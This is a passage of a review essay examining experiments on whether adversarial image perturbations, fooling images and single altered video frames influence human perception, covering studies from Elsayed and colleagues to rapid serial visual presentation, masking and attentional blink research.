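Participants could count as above chance while rarely agreeing with the machine. With 48 labels and 48 pictures, a guesser would match the machine about once, so two matches counted as above chance. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the people with exactly one match. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that about 45% of blindfolded participants would count as above chance by this measure. In the two experiments with 48 labels, none of the 335 participants matched the machine on half of the pictures.

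Agreement of 10% is nearly five times chance, so people do pick up something, but they disagree with the machine about most pictures. Much of the agreement came from a few pictures, such as one labeled "chainlink fence" that does look like a chainlink fence. In the version that asked people to guess the machine's label, agreement was at or below chance for 21 of the 48 patterns.

Zhou and Firestone suggest that applying a softmax to people's votes could also produce high confidence. Whether it does depends on how the votes are scaled. If 50 people choose between two pictures and 30 pick the first, a softmax of the raw counts gives that picture 99.995%, even if nobody was sure of their choice. A softmax of the vote shares, 0.6 and 0.4, gives it only 55%.

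Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments of their own, each with 200 people. In the first, participants chose one of four labels for each of ten patterns. When the other three labels were picked at random, participants chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the other labels shared visible features with the pattern, agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected by chance. For an orange curve that the network called a volcano, for example, these labels included "table lamp" and "missile".

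This suggests that people use colours and shapes to rule out unlikely labels, without recognising a particular object. However, neither figure is a neutral measure of how similar people and networks are, because random competing labels make agreement easier and the ones the researchers picked by eye make it harder.

Agreement also depends on which pictures are chosen. For the same ten classes, it was well above chance on the patterns that other people had rated most like the class, and below chance on those rated least like it. The network was more than 99% confident about both sets. For static made by following gradients, people choosing among three pictures did no better than chance overall, and no single picture was above chance.

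In the last experiment, at least nine of ten networks gave each picture the same label. People still chose that label less often than chance when the alternatives were competitive. The researchers had based those alternatives on labels that 20 other people suggested, so participants were choosing between the networks' answer and answers people tend to give.

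## People shown adversarial images for a fraction of a second

The people who guessed labels for fooling images had unlimited viewing time, and most of the images showed no real object. An adversarial attack on people would instead alter a photograph they recognise so that they name something else. Experimenters compute the alteration using neural networks, then test whether it also fools people.

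In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether adversarial images fool people by showing 38 participants each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds. With more time, people rarely mislabel a clear photograph, so a small effect would barely change their accuracy. A short exposure also limits feedback between brain areas, which may make human vision behave more like a network that passes information in only one direction.

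### A flipped perturbation and a forced mistake

Each session used one pair of classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage. A participant sat 61 cm from a screen with a high refresh rate and looked at a cross. A photograph 15 cm wide replaced the cross, and then ten high-contrast random patterns covered the same spot for 20 milliseconds each. The participant pressed one of two buttons to choose one of the two classes. Each person completed between 140 and 950 trials.

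The researchers computed the perturbations on ten ImageNet networks at once, because a perturbation that fools many networks is more likely to fool one it was not made for. They placed a layer in front of each network to imitate the eye by blurring the image more towards its edges, so the attack couldn't rely on detail that a person looking at the centre would miss. For a photograph of a cat, the attack raised the probability the networks gave to "dog". The perturbations had an ε of 32, which is large enough for people to see on a screen.

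Participants saw four kinds of image:

| Condition | Image | Correct answer available |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | A photograph from one of the two classes | Yes |
| Adversarial | The photograph, perturbed towards the other class | Yes |
| Flipped | The photograph, with the same perturbation turned upside down | Yes |
| False | A photograph of something else, perturbed towards one of the two classes (ε = 40) | No |

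The flipped condition tests whether noise of the same size and texture lowers accuracy as much when it doesn't line up with the object. On two networks outside the ensemble, the attacks succeeded in 57% to 89% of cases, while the flipped perturbation changed fewer than 1.5% of predictions.

In the false condition, participants must choose between two wrong answers. For example, a participant sorting cats from dogs might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog". Poor image quality can't explain a preference for "dog", because the aeroplane is no more a dog than a cat. If the perturbation has no effect, people should choose its target half the time.

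In all three groups, people chose the target significantly more often than that. The bias was strongest for spiders and snakes and weakest for vegetables. It was significant among quick responses but not among slow ones. Elsayed and colleagues also report that people responded faster in groups where the bias was stronger, with a correlation of −1, but this is based on only three group averages.

When the correct answer was available, most participants did worse on the adversarial images:

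| Group | People tested | Less accurate than on clean images | Less accurate than on flipped images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spiders and snakes | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

The comparison with flipped images matters more, but the number of people who did worse on the adversarial images is only modest evidence of a difference. In the pets group, 22 of 35 people did worse on them. If the two perturbations were equally disruptive, at least that many would do so about 9% of the time. The corresponding chance is 8% for spiders and snakes and 1% for vegetables. The difference was clearer when averaged over all trials (p < 0.001 for pets and vegetables, and p = 0.05 for spiders and snakes).

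Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reanalysed these data in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* and estimated the extra errors at 4 to 9 percentage points. Cohen's d, the difference divided by the spread of the scores, was 0.66. The analysis treats the 91 results from 38 people as if each came from a different person, so the range is probably a little too narrow.

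### Why the perturbations might mean something to people

Elsayed and colleagues noticed that their perturbations often broke up an object's edges, added new ones or changed its texture. They did not test which of these changes mattered. In one example, a cat looked less like a dog when the attack used fewer networks.

Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* that the number of networks could matter because each may contribute its own noise and only part of a shape. This would explain why a perturbation from one network usually looks like noise. For each of 200 photographs, the researchers averaged perturbations computed on 270 networks from ten slightly noisy copies. Participants saw only the averaged perturbation, rescaled to make it visible, and chose one of 20 labels. They correctly named the object in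 the original photograph 80.7% of the time, against 5% for guessing.

The shape was typically the original object with light and dark reversed, so adding it to the photograph weakened the object's features. Targeted attacks more often added features of another class. Both effects could influence a person. But Elsayed and colleagues used ten networks, and their participants saw the perturbation on top of a photograph, so this explanation is plausible but not demonstrated.

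The simulated eye appears to matter less. Elsayed and colleagues suspected it was important, but Veerabadran and colleagues did not find a reliably strong benefit from it.

### The same bias without a time limit

Elsayed and colleagues argued that their perturbations fooled people only because viewing time was short, but they had little evidence about longer viewing. After the experiment, 13 people answered an email survey about one image, a spider that participants had often taken for a snake. For the other images, the researchers mainly invited readers to look for themselves.

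Veerabadran and colleagues, who included most of the same researchers, later repeated the cat and dog task online with 50 people and no time limit. Participants mislabelled 13.5% of the adversarial images and 8.9% of the flipped controls. The researchers suggest that a perturbation this large may cover the features that distinguish a cat from a dog, while the flipped version leaves them visible.

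Their main experiments used smaller perturbations, with an ε of 2, 4, 8 or 16. ImageNet has 120 classes for dog breeds but none for dogs in general, so they computed one score for the whole category:

S = log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ) − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The first sum covers the logits of all dog breeds, and the second covers those of all other classes. For a single network, S is the log odds that the softmax assigns to "dog of any breed". The attack also randomly rotated, resized and moved the image while computing the perturbation, because online participants have different screens and sit at different distances from them.

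Participants saw two versions of the same photograph side by side, for as long as they liked, and chose the one that looked more like a named class. The last column gives the 95% range for how far their choices exceeded the 50% expected by chance, over all four perturbation sizes:

| Experiment | People | The two versions | Bias above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 389 | Perturbed to look more, or less, like its true class | 3 to 5 points |
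| 3 | 396 | Perturbed towards a wrong class, or with that perturbation mirrored left to right | 5 to 7 points |
| 4 | 389 | Perturbed towards one wrong class, or towards another | 5 to 7 points |

In Experiment 2, people might have just chosen the sharper picture. In Experiment 3, the mirrored perturbation was less noticeable, but a further test indicated that people did not choose on that basis. Experiment 4 is the most convincing because participants judged the same pairs under two questions. For example, they might be asked which of two omelettes looked more like a cat and, separately, which looked more like a truck. Someone who always preferred the clearer picture would give the same answer to both questions and score 50%. However, these questions hardly make sense, so people may have interpreted them in different ways.

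The bias grew with ε but was detectable even at the smallest value. At ε = 2, people in Experiment 4 chose the version the networks predicted 52% of the time. Cohen's d at this ε was between 0.18 and 0.20 in the three experiments.

Those values depend on the number of trials as well as on perception. Each person judged 96 pairs, or about 24 for each ε if the sizes were equally common. With 24 trials, chance alone gives individual scores a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, so a 2-point shift gives a d of about 0.2. With four times as many trials, the same bias could produce a d nearly twice as large.

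When participants only had to classify a single perturbed image, they made few errors even at ε = 16, and none of these experiments made people mistake an omelette for a cat. The perturbation instead influenced choices that the main content of the photograph did not help them make.

### How much time has to do with it

Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations for the role of time. Further processing in the brain might protect people, or people might be vulnerable to other perturbations that can't be generated with feedforward networks. Both explanations assume that people with enough time are not fooled, but results from people with no time limit weaken that assumption.

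When people had unlimited time in the cat and dog task, their error rate was 4.6 percentage points higher on adversarial images than on flipped ones, within the range of 4 to 9 points for brief exposures. That was a relative increase of about half, compared with at most 36% in the brief test if people there mislabelled at least a quarter of the flipped images, which fits their accuracy of roughly 75% on clean ones. Extra time therefore made people more accurate overall without clearly reducing the effect of the perturbation.

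The comparison is rough because the untimed test used different people, uncontrolled screens and only one pair of classes. Obscured features would also stay obscured however long people looked. A better test would show the same people the same images for several durations, from about 60 milliseconds to several seconds, and include the false condition at each duration.

Lack of time still explains part of the original result. A brief, masked image gives people less evidence about what the photograph shows, so a weak influence decides more of their answers. Experiments 2 to 4 had a similar effect because they asked questions that people could not answer from the photograph itself. Both designs reveal a small bias that people seldom act on in ordinary viewing, but short exposure does not seem to create it.

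The slower responses in the false condition are inconclusive. Everyone saw the image for the same 63 or 71 milliseconds, so the slower participants spent the extra time deciding. They may have overcome the bias by thinking, or the perturbation may have been weaker on the images that made them hesitate.

### Perturbations from adversarially trained networks

Perturbations affect people much more when they come from an adversarially trained network. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) compared perturbations from an ordinary ResNet-50 with those from three adversarially trained versions. The 119 online participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds, with no mask, and chose one of nine animal categories.

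Gaziv and colleagues limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation instead of the largest change to any one value. An image had 150,528 values between 0 and 1, and the main limit was 30. Spread evenly, a change of length 30 moves each value by 30/√150,528, or 0.077, which is about 20 units on the 0 to 255 scale. Within the same limit, the attack could instead turn 300 pixels from black to white and leave the rest of the picture untouched. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart by this measure, and they estimated that random changes of up to 30 do not disturb human recognition.

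When perturbations were limited to a length of 30, those from a network trained against changes of length 3 made people choose a category other than the original about 90% of the time, while those from the ordinary network had almost no effect. When the attacker aimed for a particular wrong animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for random guessing among nine categories.

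A simpler way to suggest another animal is to blend in part of a photograph of it. Under the same size limit, this did not make people choose that animal more often than they did with unaltered images. A change of that size is therefore not enough by itself, and must also follow the right pattern, which comes from the network. The attack also worked on images unlike those in the main set, with success rates of 51% for other pictures of the same animals, 55% for pictures from the internet and social media, and 70% for plain noise.

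Attacks that aimed only to disrupt the category gave much the same results at exposures between 100 and 800 milliseconds. The longest of these exposures is more than ten times as long as participants had in the 2018 experiment, so lack of time is unlikely to explain the effect.

A possible explanation is that the perturbation turns the picture into one of a different animal. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small, scattered changes, so an attacker has to alter features that matter more, and people may use those features too. In that case, people who report a different animal are describing the altered picture correctly.

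Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that attacks can make people mislabel images even with an ε of 8. They altered the 10,000 small test images of CIFAR-10 to fool a highly robust network and collected the 2,629 that it mislabelled. Three people and the AI model GPT-4 then labelled these altered images. The people's accuracy was on average about 25 percentage points lower than on the clean versions.

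The researchers classed 727 of the attacked images as "invalid" because they no longer fitted their original label. They did not class an image as invalid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, often because the image now seemed to show the wrong object clearly. All three people belonged to the research team, and the images are only 32 pixels wide, so these figures may not hold for other viewers or larger photographs.

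If the judgement of people with unlimited time determines what an image shows, they can't be wrong about it, which makes it difficult to say that an image has fooled them. Elsayed and colleagues avoided this problem by treating the label of the clean photograph as correct and assuming that the perturbation was too small to change it. That assumption is reasonable where people with more time still see the original object. It is much less secure for perturbations computed with a robust network at a budget of 30, so the 90% rate shows how easily a computed change can alter what people report, but not how often they are mistaken.

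### Recordings from monkeys

Neural recordings measure how strongly cells respond, so researchers can use them without deciding which label is correct. Veerabadran and colleagues describe an earlier study in which researchers trained a network to match face-selective neurons in macaques and used it to alter pictures. Both people and monkeys categorised the pictures as the network predicted, but the alterations were easy to see.

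Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, used much subtler changes. They recorded from three macaques' inferior temporal cortex, an area at the end of the brain's main pathway for recognising objects. On the first day, they measured how sites in this area, typically ten, responded to natural images. Overnight, they fitted a network to those responses and computed perturbations for new images. The next day, they compared the monkeys' responses to the clean and perturbed versions.

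One goal was to raise the activity of a single site without affecting its neighbours. The example below comes from a group of seven sites and 50 images:

| Target site | Range on clean images | Average on perturbed images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54–294 spikes per second | 514 |
| 2 | 78–223 spikes per second | 252 |
| 3 | 27–164 spikes per second | 152 |

The other sites changed little. For two of the three targets, perturbations that the researchers found nearly imperceptible raised the average response above any response to the clean images. The actual effects were generally weaker than the network predicted. The network also predicted that no fixed perturbation would work across images, so each image needed its own perturbation.

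The recordings show that high-level visual neurons in monkeys can respond strongly to subtle, computed changes to an image. This makes an effect on recognition more plausible but does not demonstrate one, because the monkeys did not have to identify anything. Recognition also depends on many more cells, so a large change at a few sites might have little influence on what an animal recognises.

### Whether these count as adversarial examples

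Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, argue that nobody has found a true adversarial example for people. With a network, an attacker can take almost any image and make a tiny change that causes the network to assign it almost any wrong class. In their example, a change limited to 1% of the pixel range (an ε of about 2.6) was enough to make a ResNet-50 label a photograph of bananas as a crocodile.

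The researchers conjecture that no change within the 1% limit could make a person see a crocodile in the image of bananas, because people rely on shape and such a small change can't alter an object's outline much. They say they would be proved wrong if people chose "crocodile" over "banana" after looking directly at the changed image for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds.

Wichmann and Geirhos criticize the 2018 experiment by this standard. Its pairs of classes were closely related, its images extended well into peripheral vision, and its exposures were so short that people were only about 75% accurate on clean images. If people already confuse a cat with a dog, a slight perturbation is enough to change their answer. They accept that the perturbations carry some meaning for people, but they distinguish a shift in a difficult choice from the failure seen in networks. They make a similar distinction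 for fooling images, where people may predict a network's label without making the same mistake.

Elsayed and colleagues define an adversarial example more broadly, as an input designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it is imperceptible. They add that requiring imperceptibility would rule out human examples from the start, since a change in what people see is by definition perceptible. This point about definitions is fair, but it does not remove the need to limit the size of the change, because without a limit an attacker could replace the bananas with a photograph of a crocodile.

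The best reply comes from combining the later experiments, each of which removes some of the original restrictions:

| Requirement | Elsayed and colleagues | Veerabadran and colleagues, Experiment 4 | Gaziv and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated classes | No | Yes, such as elephant and clock | Partly, nine kinds of animal |
| At least 100 to 200 ms of viewing | No, 63 or 71 ms | Yes, no time limit | Yes, 200 ms |
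| Change within 1% of the range | No, 12.5% | Yes, at ε = 2 | No, about 8% on average |
| People name the wrong class | Sometimes | No, they compare two versions | Yes, usually |

No column meets all four requirements. Veerabadran and colleagues used a small enough change but found only a slight preference. Gaziv and colleagues produced the targeted errors that the objection requires, but with a change nearly eight times the 1% limit. With their most effective network, people chose the target more than 10% of the time only once the budget reached about 9, or roughly 6 units per value.

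These experiments therefore don't refute the crocodile conjecture. They do count against a broader belief that people are stable against any change small enough that random noise of the same size would be harmless. How much that matters depends on what counts as "small" and on whether the altered picture still shows the original object.

### People and networks compared

Adversarial images affect ordinary networks much more than people, even when both face the same test. In the 2018 experiment, adversarial images raised people's errors by 4 to 9 points over the flipped control. For the two test networks, the gap between the attack and the flipped control was at least 55 points.

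At ε = 2, people chose the version favoured by the attack 52% of the time, and a network that had no part in making the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. If the perturbation decides a fraction s of the choices and the rest are random, the favoured version is chosen s + (1 − s)/2 of the time, so s is 0.04 for people and about 0.71 for the network. Veerabadran and colleagues note that inattentive participants may account for a small part of the difference.

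Adversarially trained networks are much closer to people in their sensitivity to perturbations. Gaziv and colleagues tested perturbations from one such network on a second network with the same training but different starting weights. Perturbations typically had to be about twice as large for people to abandon the original category at the same rate as the second network.

The type of network also affects which images people prefer, though less strongly. Veerabadran and colleagues compared convolutional networks with transformers of similar accuracy. People chose the convolutional networks' perturbations 51.5% of the time and the transformers' 52.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. When people chose directly between the two kinds at ε = 16, they clearly favoured the transformers' images as more like the target class. The transformers' perturbations contained more edges, and people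 tended to prefer the image whose perturbation had stronger edges, although the correlation was only 0.16.

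## People shown rapid sequences and single altered frames

The human experiments described so far used single photographs. In a video, each frame comes between others that show nearly the same scene and lasts only 33 milliseconds at 30 frames per second, or 40 milliseconds at 25. A viewer might miss an altered frame, or might notice it and still name the right action.

### Whether viewers notice one altered frame

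Hwang and colleagues asked 15 people to look for the altered frame in their one-frame attacks, which had fooled video networks on most clips. They made 48 attacked clips from four videos, using three target networks and an ε of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Participants watched an original and its attacked version in random order, for three seconds each with a grey screen in between, then said whether they had noticed a difference. Some pairs showed the same original twice to measure how often people reported a difference that didn't exist.

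Participants reported a difference less often for the attacked clips than for the identical pairs. When they saw the altered frames as still images for two seconds each, they noticed the change fairly easily, especially at larger values of ε. They also easily noticed a flicker attack that changes the colour of every frame. The noise in the altered frames was therefore visible, but people missed it when an altered frame passed quickly between clean ones.

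The attacked clips can't have looked more alike than identical ones, so the lower rate probably reflects chance or guessing. If all 15 people judged all 48 clips, they made 720 judgements, but the paper doesn't give the number of identical pairs, which limits the comparison's precision. Four videos are a small sample of scenes, and noise may be easier to see against a plain wall or a clear sky. But these participants were looking for a difference, so ordinary viewers would probably notice even less.

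The test measured only whether participants noticed the altered frame. They did not name the action in each clip, so the results don't show whether the frame would affect how they label the action. *Detecting meaning in RSVP at 13 ms per picture* (Potter, Wyble and colleagues, 2013) describes experiments in which a word appears for 25 to 60 milliseconds just before another word. Even when people can't identify the first word, they respond faster and more accurately to the second if the two are related. An unnoticed frame could in principle similarly influence a viewer's choice between two actions.

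### Why a short frame can disappear

Showing an image briefly doesn't by itself keep people from recognizing it. *Rapid visual categorization is not guided by early salience-based selection* (Tsotsos, Kotseruba and Wloka, 2019) describes an experiment in which people saw photographs for 20 milliseconds and decided whether each contained an animal. They were right 94% of the time. No pattern followed the photograph, so their visual systems could keep processing it after it left the screen.

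In backward masking, a pattern shown straight after the image cuts that processing short. In another animal-detection experiment that Potter and colleagues describe, people performed at chance when a textured pattern appeared 6 milliseconds after the photograph. They did better than chance from 12 milliseconds and were close to their best performance by 44 milliseconds, which is slightly longer than one frame of ordinary video.

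In a video, the next frame acts as the mask. A one-frame attack is especially hard to notice because the neighbouring frames show the same scene, so a viewer who misses the noise still sees a consistent clip. A frame with different content should be easier to notice. At 25 frames per second, the car pictures that Hosseini and colleagues inserted into other videos would also have lasted 40 milliseconds each, and experiments with rapid sequences suggest that people would sometimes recognise them.

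### Recognising pictures at 13 milliseconds each

In rapid serial visual presentation (RSVP), pictures follow one another in the same place. Potter and colleagues showed 32 people sequences of six unfamiliar photographs, with no gaps, at 13, 27, 53 or 80 milliseconds per picture. Participants had to report whether a sequence included a picture that fitted a short name, such as "bear catching fish". Half read the name before the sequence and half only afterwards. The named picture always had other pictures before and after it.

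Some people say "yes" more readily than others. To allow for this, the researchers calculated a sensitivity score:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of "yes" answers when the picture was present, F is the share when it was absent, and z converts a share into a position on a normal curve. Someone who only guesses says "yes" equally often in both cases and scores 0.

Tsotsos and colleagues report that people who read the picture's name after a six-picture sequence correctly said "yes" about 60% of the time when the picture had appeared for 13 milliseconds, and 73% of the time at 80 milliseconds. When the picture was absent, they wrongly said "yes" about 25% of the time, averaged over all durations. Rates of 60% and 25% give a d′ of 0.25 + 0.67, or about 0.9.

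A second experiment used 12 pictures and 32 other people. The table gives the average d′ at 13 milliseconds, worked out from the published test statistics:

| Pictures in the sequence | Name given before | Name given afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.72 | 1.10 |
| 12 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

All four values are significantly above zero, but they are imprecise. In the group that read the name after six pictures, d′ was higher at 13 milliseconds than at 27 (0.68), although every theory under discussion predicts that more time helps.

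After each sequence that had contained the named picture, participants chose between two photographs that both fitted the name. In the six-picture experiment, they chose correctly 73% of the time when they had detected the picture and 52% of the time, close to guessing, when they had missed it. Participants who detected a picture therefore retained some of its visual detail as well as its general meaning.

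People shown rapid sequences of pictures miss many of them and sometimes report one that wasn't there. These errors occur without adversarial perturbation, and they don't show that an attacker could choose which wrong answer people give.

Recognition also depends on the picture. *Enhanced recognition of memorable pictures in ultra-fast RSVP* (Broers, Potter and Nieuwenstein, 2017) compared photographs that people in an earlier study had remembered well with ones they had usually forgotten. Sixteen people saw sequences of six pictures and then decided whether a test picture had been among them. Even at 13 milliseconds per picture, they recognised the memorable ones better, by 0.13 to 0.73 in d′ (the 95% range). At 80 milliseconds the advantage was 0.89 to 1.65. Recognition of the forgettable pictures did not improve between 13 and 80 milliseconds. The memorable set included many people and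 indoor scenes, and the forgettable set had more outdoor views. A single frame may therefore be more likely to influence viewers if it shows a person close up than if it shows a landscape.

### Whether the pictures masked one another

In these experiments, the only masks were the other photographs. Large areas without edges in a photograph, such as sky, may not interrupt processing of the matching part of the previous picture. A picture shown for 13 milliseconds would then be processed for longer than that.

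Replacing the surrounding photographs with patterns greatly affects how well people detect the named picture. With photographs as masks, people again detect it at 13 milliseconds. With dense coloured lines, they perform above chance at 53 and 80 milliseconds but not at 27 or 13. With overlapping coloured squares, they perform above chance at 27 milliseconds, and the evidence at 13 is inconclusive. At 80 milliseconds, however, photographs disrupt detection more than lines or squares do. One explanation is that sharp edges interfere with early stages of vision and meaningful scenes with later ones.

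Results with stronger masks therefore undermine the claim that 13 milliseconds is enough. They don't show how long people need, because a strong mask might also slow the processing it is meant to stop. Broers and colleagues' results don't show this either, since they also used photographs as masks.

The limits from these tests don't apply directly to a one-frame attack. A frame of 33 or 40 milliseconds falls between the 27 milliseconds at which the line masks prevented detection and the 53 at which they did not. Neighbouring video frames also differ greatly from a pattern of lines. Their edges mostly line up with those of the altered frame, which should hide faint noise but leave the scene easy to recognise.

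### The first forward sweep

Visual signals pass from early visual cortex, which responds to simple features such as edges, through several areas to inferior temporal cortex, which responds to whole objects. Connections also run back from later areas to earlier ones. Neuroscientists call processing recurrent when it uses these return connections or connections within an area.

Potter and colleagues cite an estimate that a signal needs at least 50 milliseconds to travel up through several visual areas and back. If a mask arrives sooner, it may replace the picture in the early areas before the feedback returns. Recognition would then depend mostly on the first forward sweep.

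Theories that hold feedback is necessary for conscious recognition predict a sharp drop in performance when images are shown for less than about 50 milliseconds. Potter and colleagues found a gradual decline instead and concluded that a forward sweep can be enough. That conclusion depends on how well the masking blocked feedback. It also has little bearing on Elsayed and colleagues' experiment with adversarial photographs, which showed each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, longer than the estimated minimum for feedback.

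Recordings from monkeys give some support to the idea of a fast forward sweep. Potter and colleagues describe temporal lobe neurons that responded to particular pictures shown for 200 milliseconds each. At 14 milliseconds each, the neurons still responded selectively to the same pictures, though less strongly. The monkeys only had to look at the screen, so the recordings don't show that they recognised anything. In other recordings, neurons' responses distinguished particular faces after about 90 milliseconds and began to carry more information about facial features roughly 50 milliseconds later. That later information might come from feedback, but the delay alone doesn't establish its source.

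Brain recordings from people suggest that fast sequences don't eliminate feedback. Mohsenzadeh, Qin and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes*, measured the magnetic fields produced by brain activity in 17 people. Participants saw sequences of 11 pictures, the sixth of which showed either a face or another object, and reported whether each sequence contained a face. Their d′ was 1.95 at 17 milliseconds per picture and 3.58 at 34. For someone with no preference for either answer, that is about 84% and 96% correct. The task was easier than Potter and colleagues' because participants always looked for a face.

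At each millisecond, the researchers tested how well a computer program could tell from the recordings which picture a person had seen. They also measured how clearly the recordings separated faces from objects. By combining the results with brain scans, they estimated when the two brain areas were most active in representing the pictures. The table gives the time of each peak after the picture appeared. The 500-millisecond pictures appeared alone:

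| Time per picture | Individual pictures | Faces versus objects | Early visual cortex | Inferior temporal cortex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 ms | 121 ms | 136 ms | 104 ms | 131 ms |
| 34 ms | 100 ms | 169 ms | 87 and 169 ms | 166 ms |
| 17 ms | 96 ms | 197 ms | 80 and 202 ms | 195 ms |

Faster presentation made the first response peak earlier, but delayed the separation of faces from objects by up to 61 milliseconds. If processing were a single forward sweep, the timing of each should stay about the same however long the picture lasts. Mohsenzadeh and colleagues interpret the delay as extra recurrent processing that the brain needs when a picture supplies less information. The second peak in early visual cortex fits that interpretation, because it came at almost the same time as the peak in inferior temporal cortex.

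This evidence is indirect. Peaks only 3 to 7 milliseconds apart can't establish that signals travelled from the later area back to the earlier one, and the second peak at 17 milliseconds per picture was not statistically significant. The experiment also used photographs as masks, and Mohsenzadeh and colleagues note that stronger masks might give different results. Still, the evidence makes it unsafe to assume that a short exposure turns human vision into a forward-only network.

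### Recurrence within an image and between frames

Recurrent processing in the brain is different from recurrence in a CNN+LSTM classifier. In a simplified form, the brain returns to the same image x several times:

rₖ₊₁ = G(rₖ, x)

Here r is the pattern of activity, G is the processing that updates it, and k counts the passes. Each pass can use the previous interpretation to reprocess the early visual features. An LSTM instead takes one step for each new frame, and the CNN gets no feedback from the hidden state. Even if the LSTM has classified 20 clean frames as violin playing, the CNN processes frame 21 exactly as it would without context. The LSTM can give the resulting features less weight, but it can't make the CNN process the frame again.

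Cutting short the feedback in a person's visual system makes their processing of each image more like a CNN's, but it doesn't make their memory more like an LSTM's. A failure to recognise masked photographs also can't show that people would fail as an LSTM does when an altered frame changes its hidden state.

In the brain, the two kinds of recurrence can overlap. When Mohsenzadeh and colleagues showed each picture for 17 milliseconds, the last one disappeared about 102 milliseconds after the face or object appeared, but the separation of faces from objects peaked at 197 milliseconds. The brain was still processing the face or object after the five pictures that followed it had gone. Potter and colleagues compare this to a car wash, in which several cars move through different stages at once. A later frame might therefore disrupt the processing of an earlier one before the viewer has recognised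 it. In an ordinary LSTM, a later frame can erase stored evidence from an earlier one, but it can't change the features that the CNN has already computed.

### When one item affects the next

Attending to one item in a rapid sequence can make people miss a later one, an effect called the attentional blink. In an experiment published in 1992, Raymond, Shapiro and Arnell asked people to name the only white letter in a stream of black letters and then report whether a black X had followed it. People missed the X more often when it appeared about 180 to 450 milliseconds after the white letter. In video at 25 frames per second, that is roughly the fifth to the eleventh frame after the first item.

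Images can also produce the effect, according to *Fleeting Perceptual Experience and the Possibility of Recalling Without Seeing*. The size of the effect varies with the task. In *Stressful Life Events, Cognitive Biases, and Symptoms of Depression in Young Adults*, 103 people tried to report two words from a stream. They identified the second word about 30 to 35 percentage points less often when two words separated the targets than when four or six did. In an online test in *QRTEngine*, a tool for running such experiments, people detected 54% of second targets that came immediately after the first. They detected 41% of those one position later, and detection then rose gradually.

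The better performance immediately after the first target is common but not universal. Grassi and colleagues repeated the 1992 experiment in 2020 and found a blink of similar size and duration, but its timing differed, as did performance just after the first target. The replication record in FORRT's *Temporary suppression of visual processing in an RSVP task* lists the outcome as mixed.

An attentional blink resembles an attack on an LSTM in that an event at one moment impairs the handling of later input. But a person usually just fails to report something, and recovers within about half a second. The attacked LSTM reports something false, and in most of Wei and colleagues' example clips it never recovered.

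During a blink, people also lose some kinds of information more than others. In *Perceptual Processing is Not Spared During the Attentional Blink*, people had more trouble reporting what the second target was than reporting its colour. If an inserted picture caught a viewer's attention, the viewer might see that something followed it but be unable to identify it. This would matter little for most action clips, because the 270-millisecond period is less than 4% of an average UCF101 clip and the action usually continues after it. It could matter if the correct label depended on one brief event.

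In the flashed-face distortion effect, ordinary faces aligned at the eyes begin to look grotesque when they appear in quick succession away from where a person is looking. The visual system may exaggerate the differences between each face and the ones before it. The effect shows that a sequence can distort the appearance of pictures that look normal one at a time, although viewers neither miss the faces nor mistake them for another kind of object.

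### Testing what people call an attacked clip

To compare people directly with a video classifier, researchers would record the actions people name. Participants could watch clips in which one frame or every frame is altered, and choose between the true action and the one the attacker wanted. They would also need to see the same clips with the perturbation mirrored, as a control.

The experiment should also vary the viewing conditions. If people see the whole clip, the clean frames give them ample evidence of the true action. Showing only a few frames around the altered one, followed by a strong mask, would make the perturbation more likely to affect their answers. Moving the altered frame from the start to the end would test whether people, like the LSTM, are particularly sensitive to early frames.

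Such a test would need many observations, because one altered frame among many clean ones would probably have an even smaller effect than Elsayed and colleagues' perturbations had on single photographs. If people mislabelled 10% of the control clips and 12% of the attacked ones, it would need about 3,800 judgements in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.
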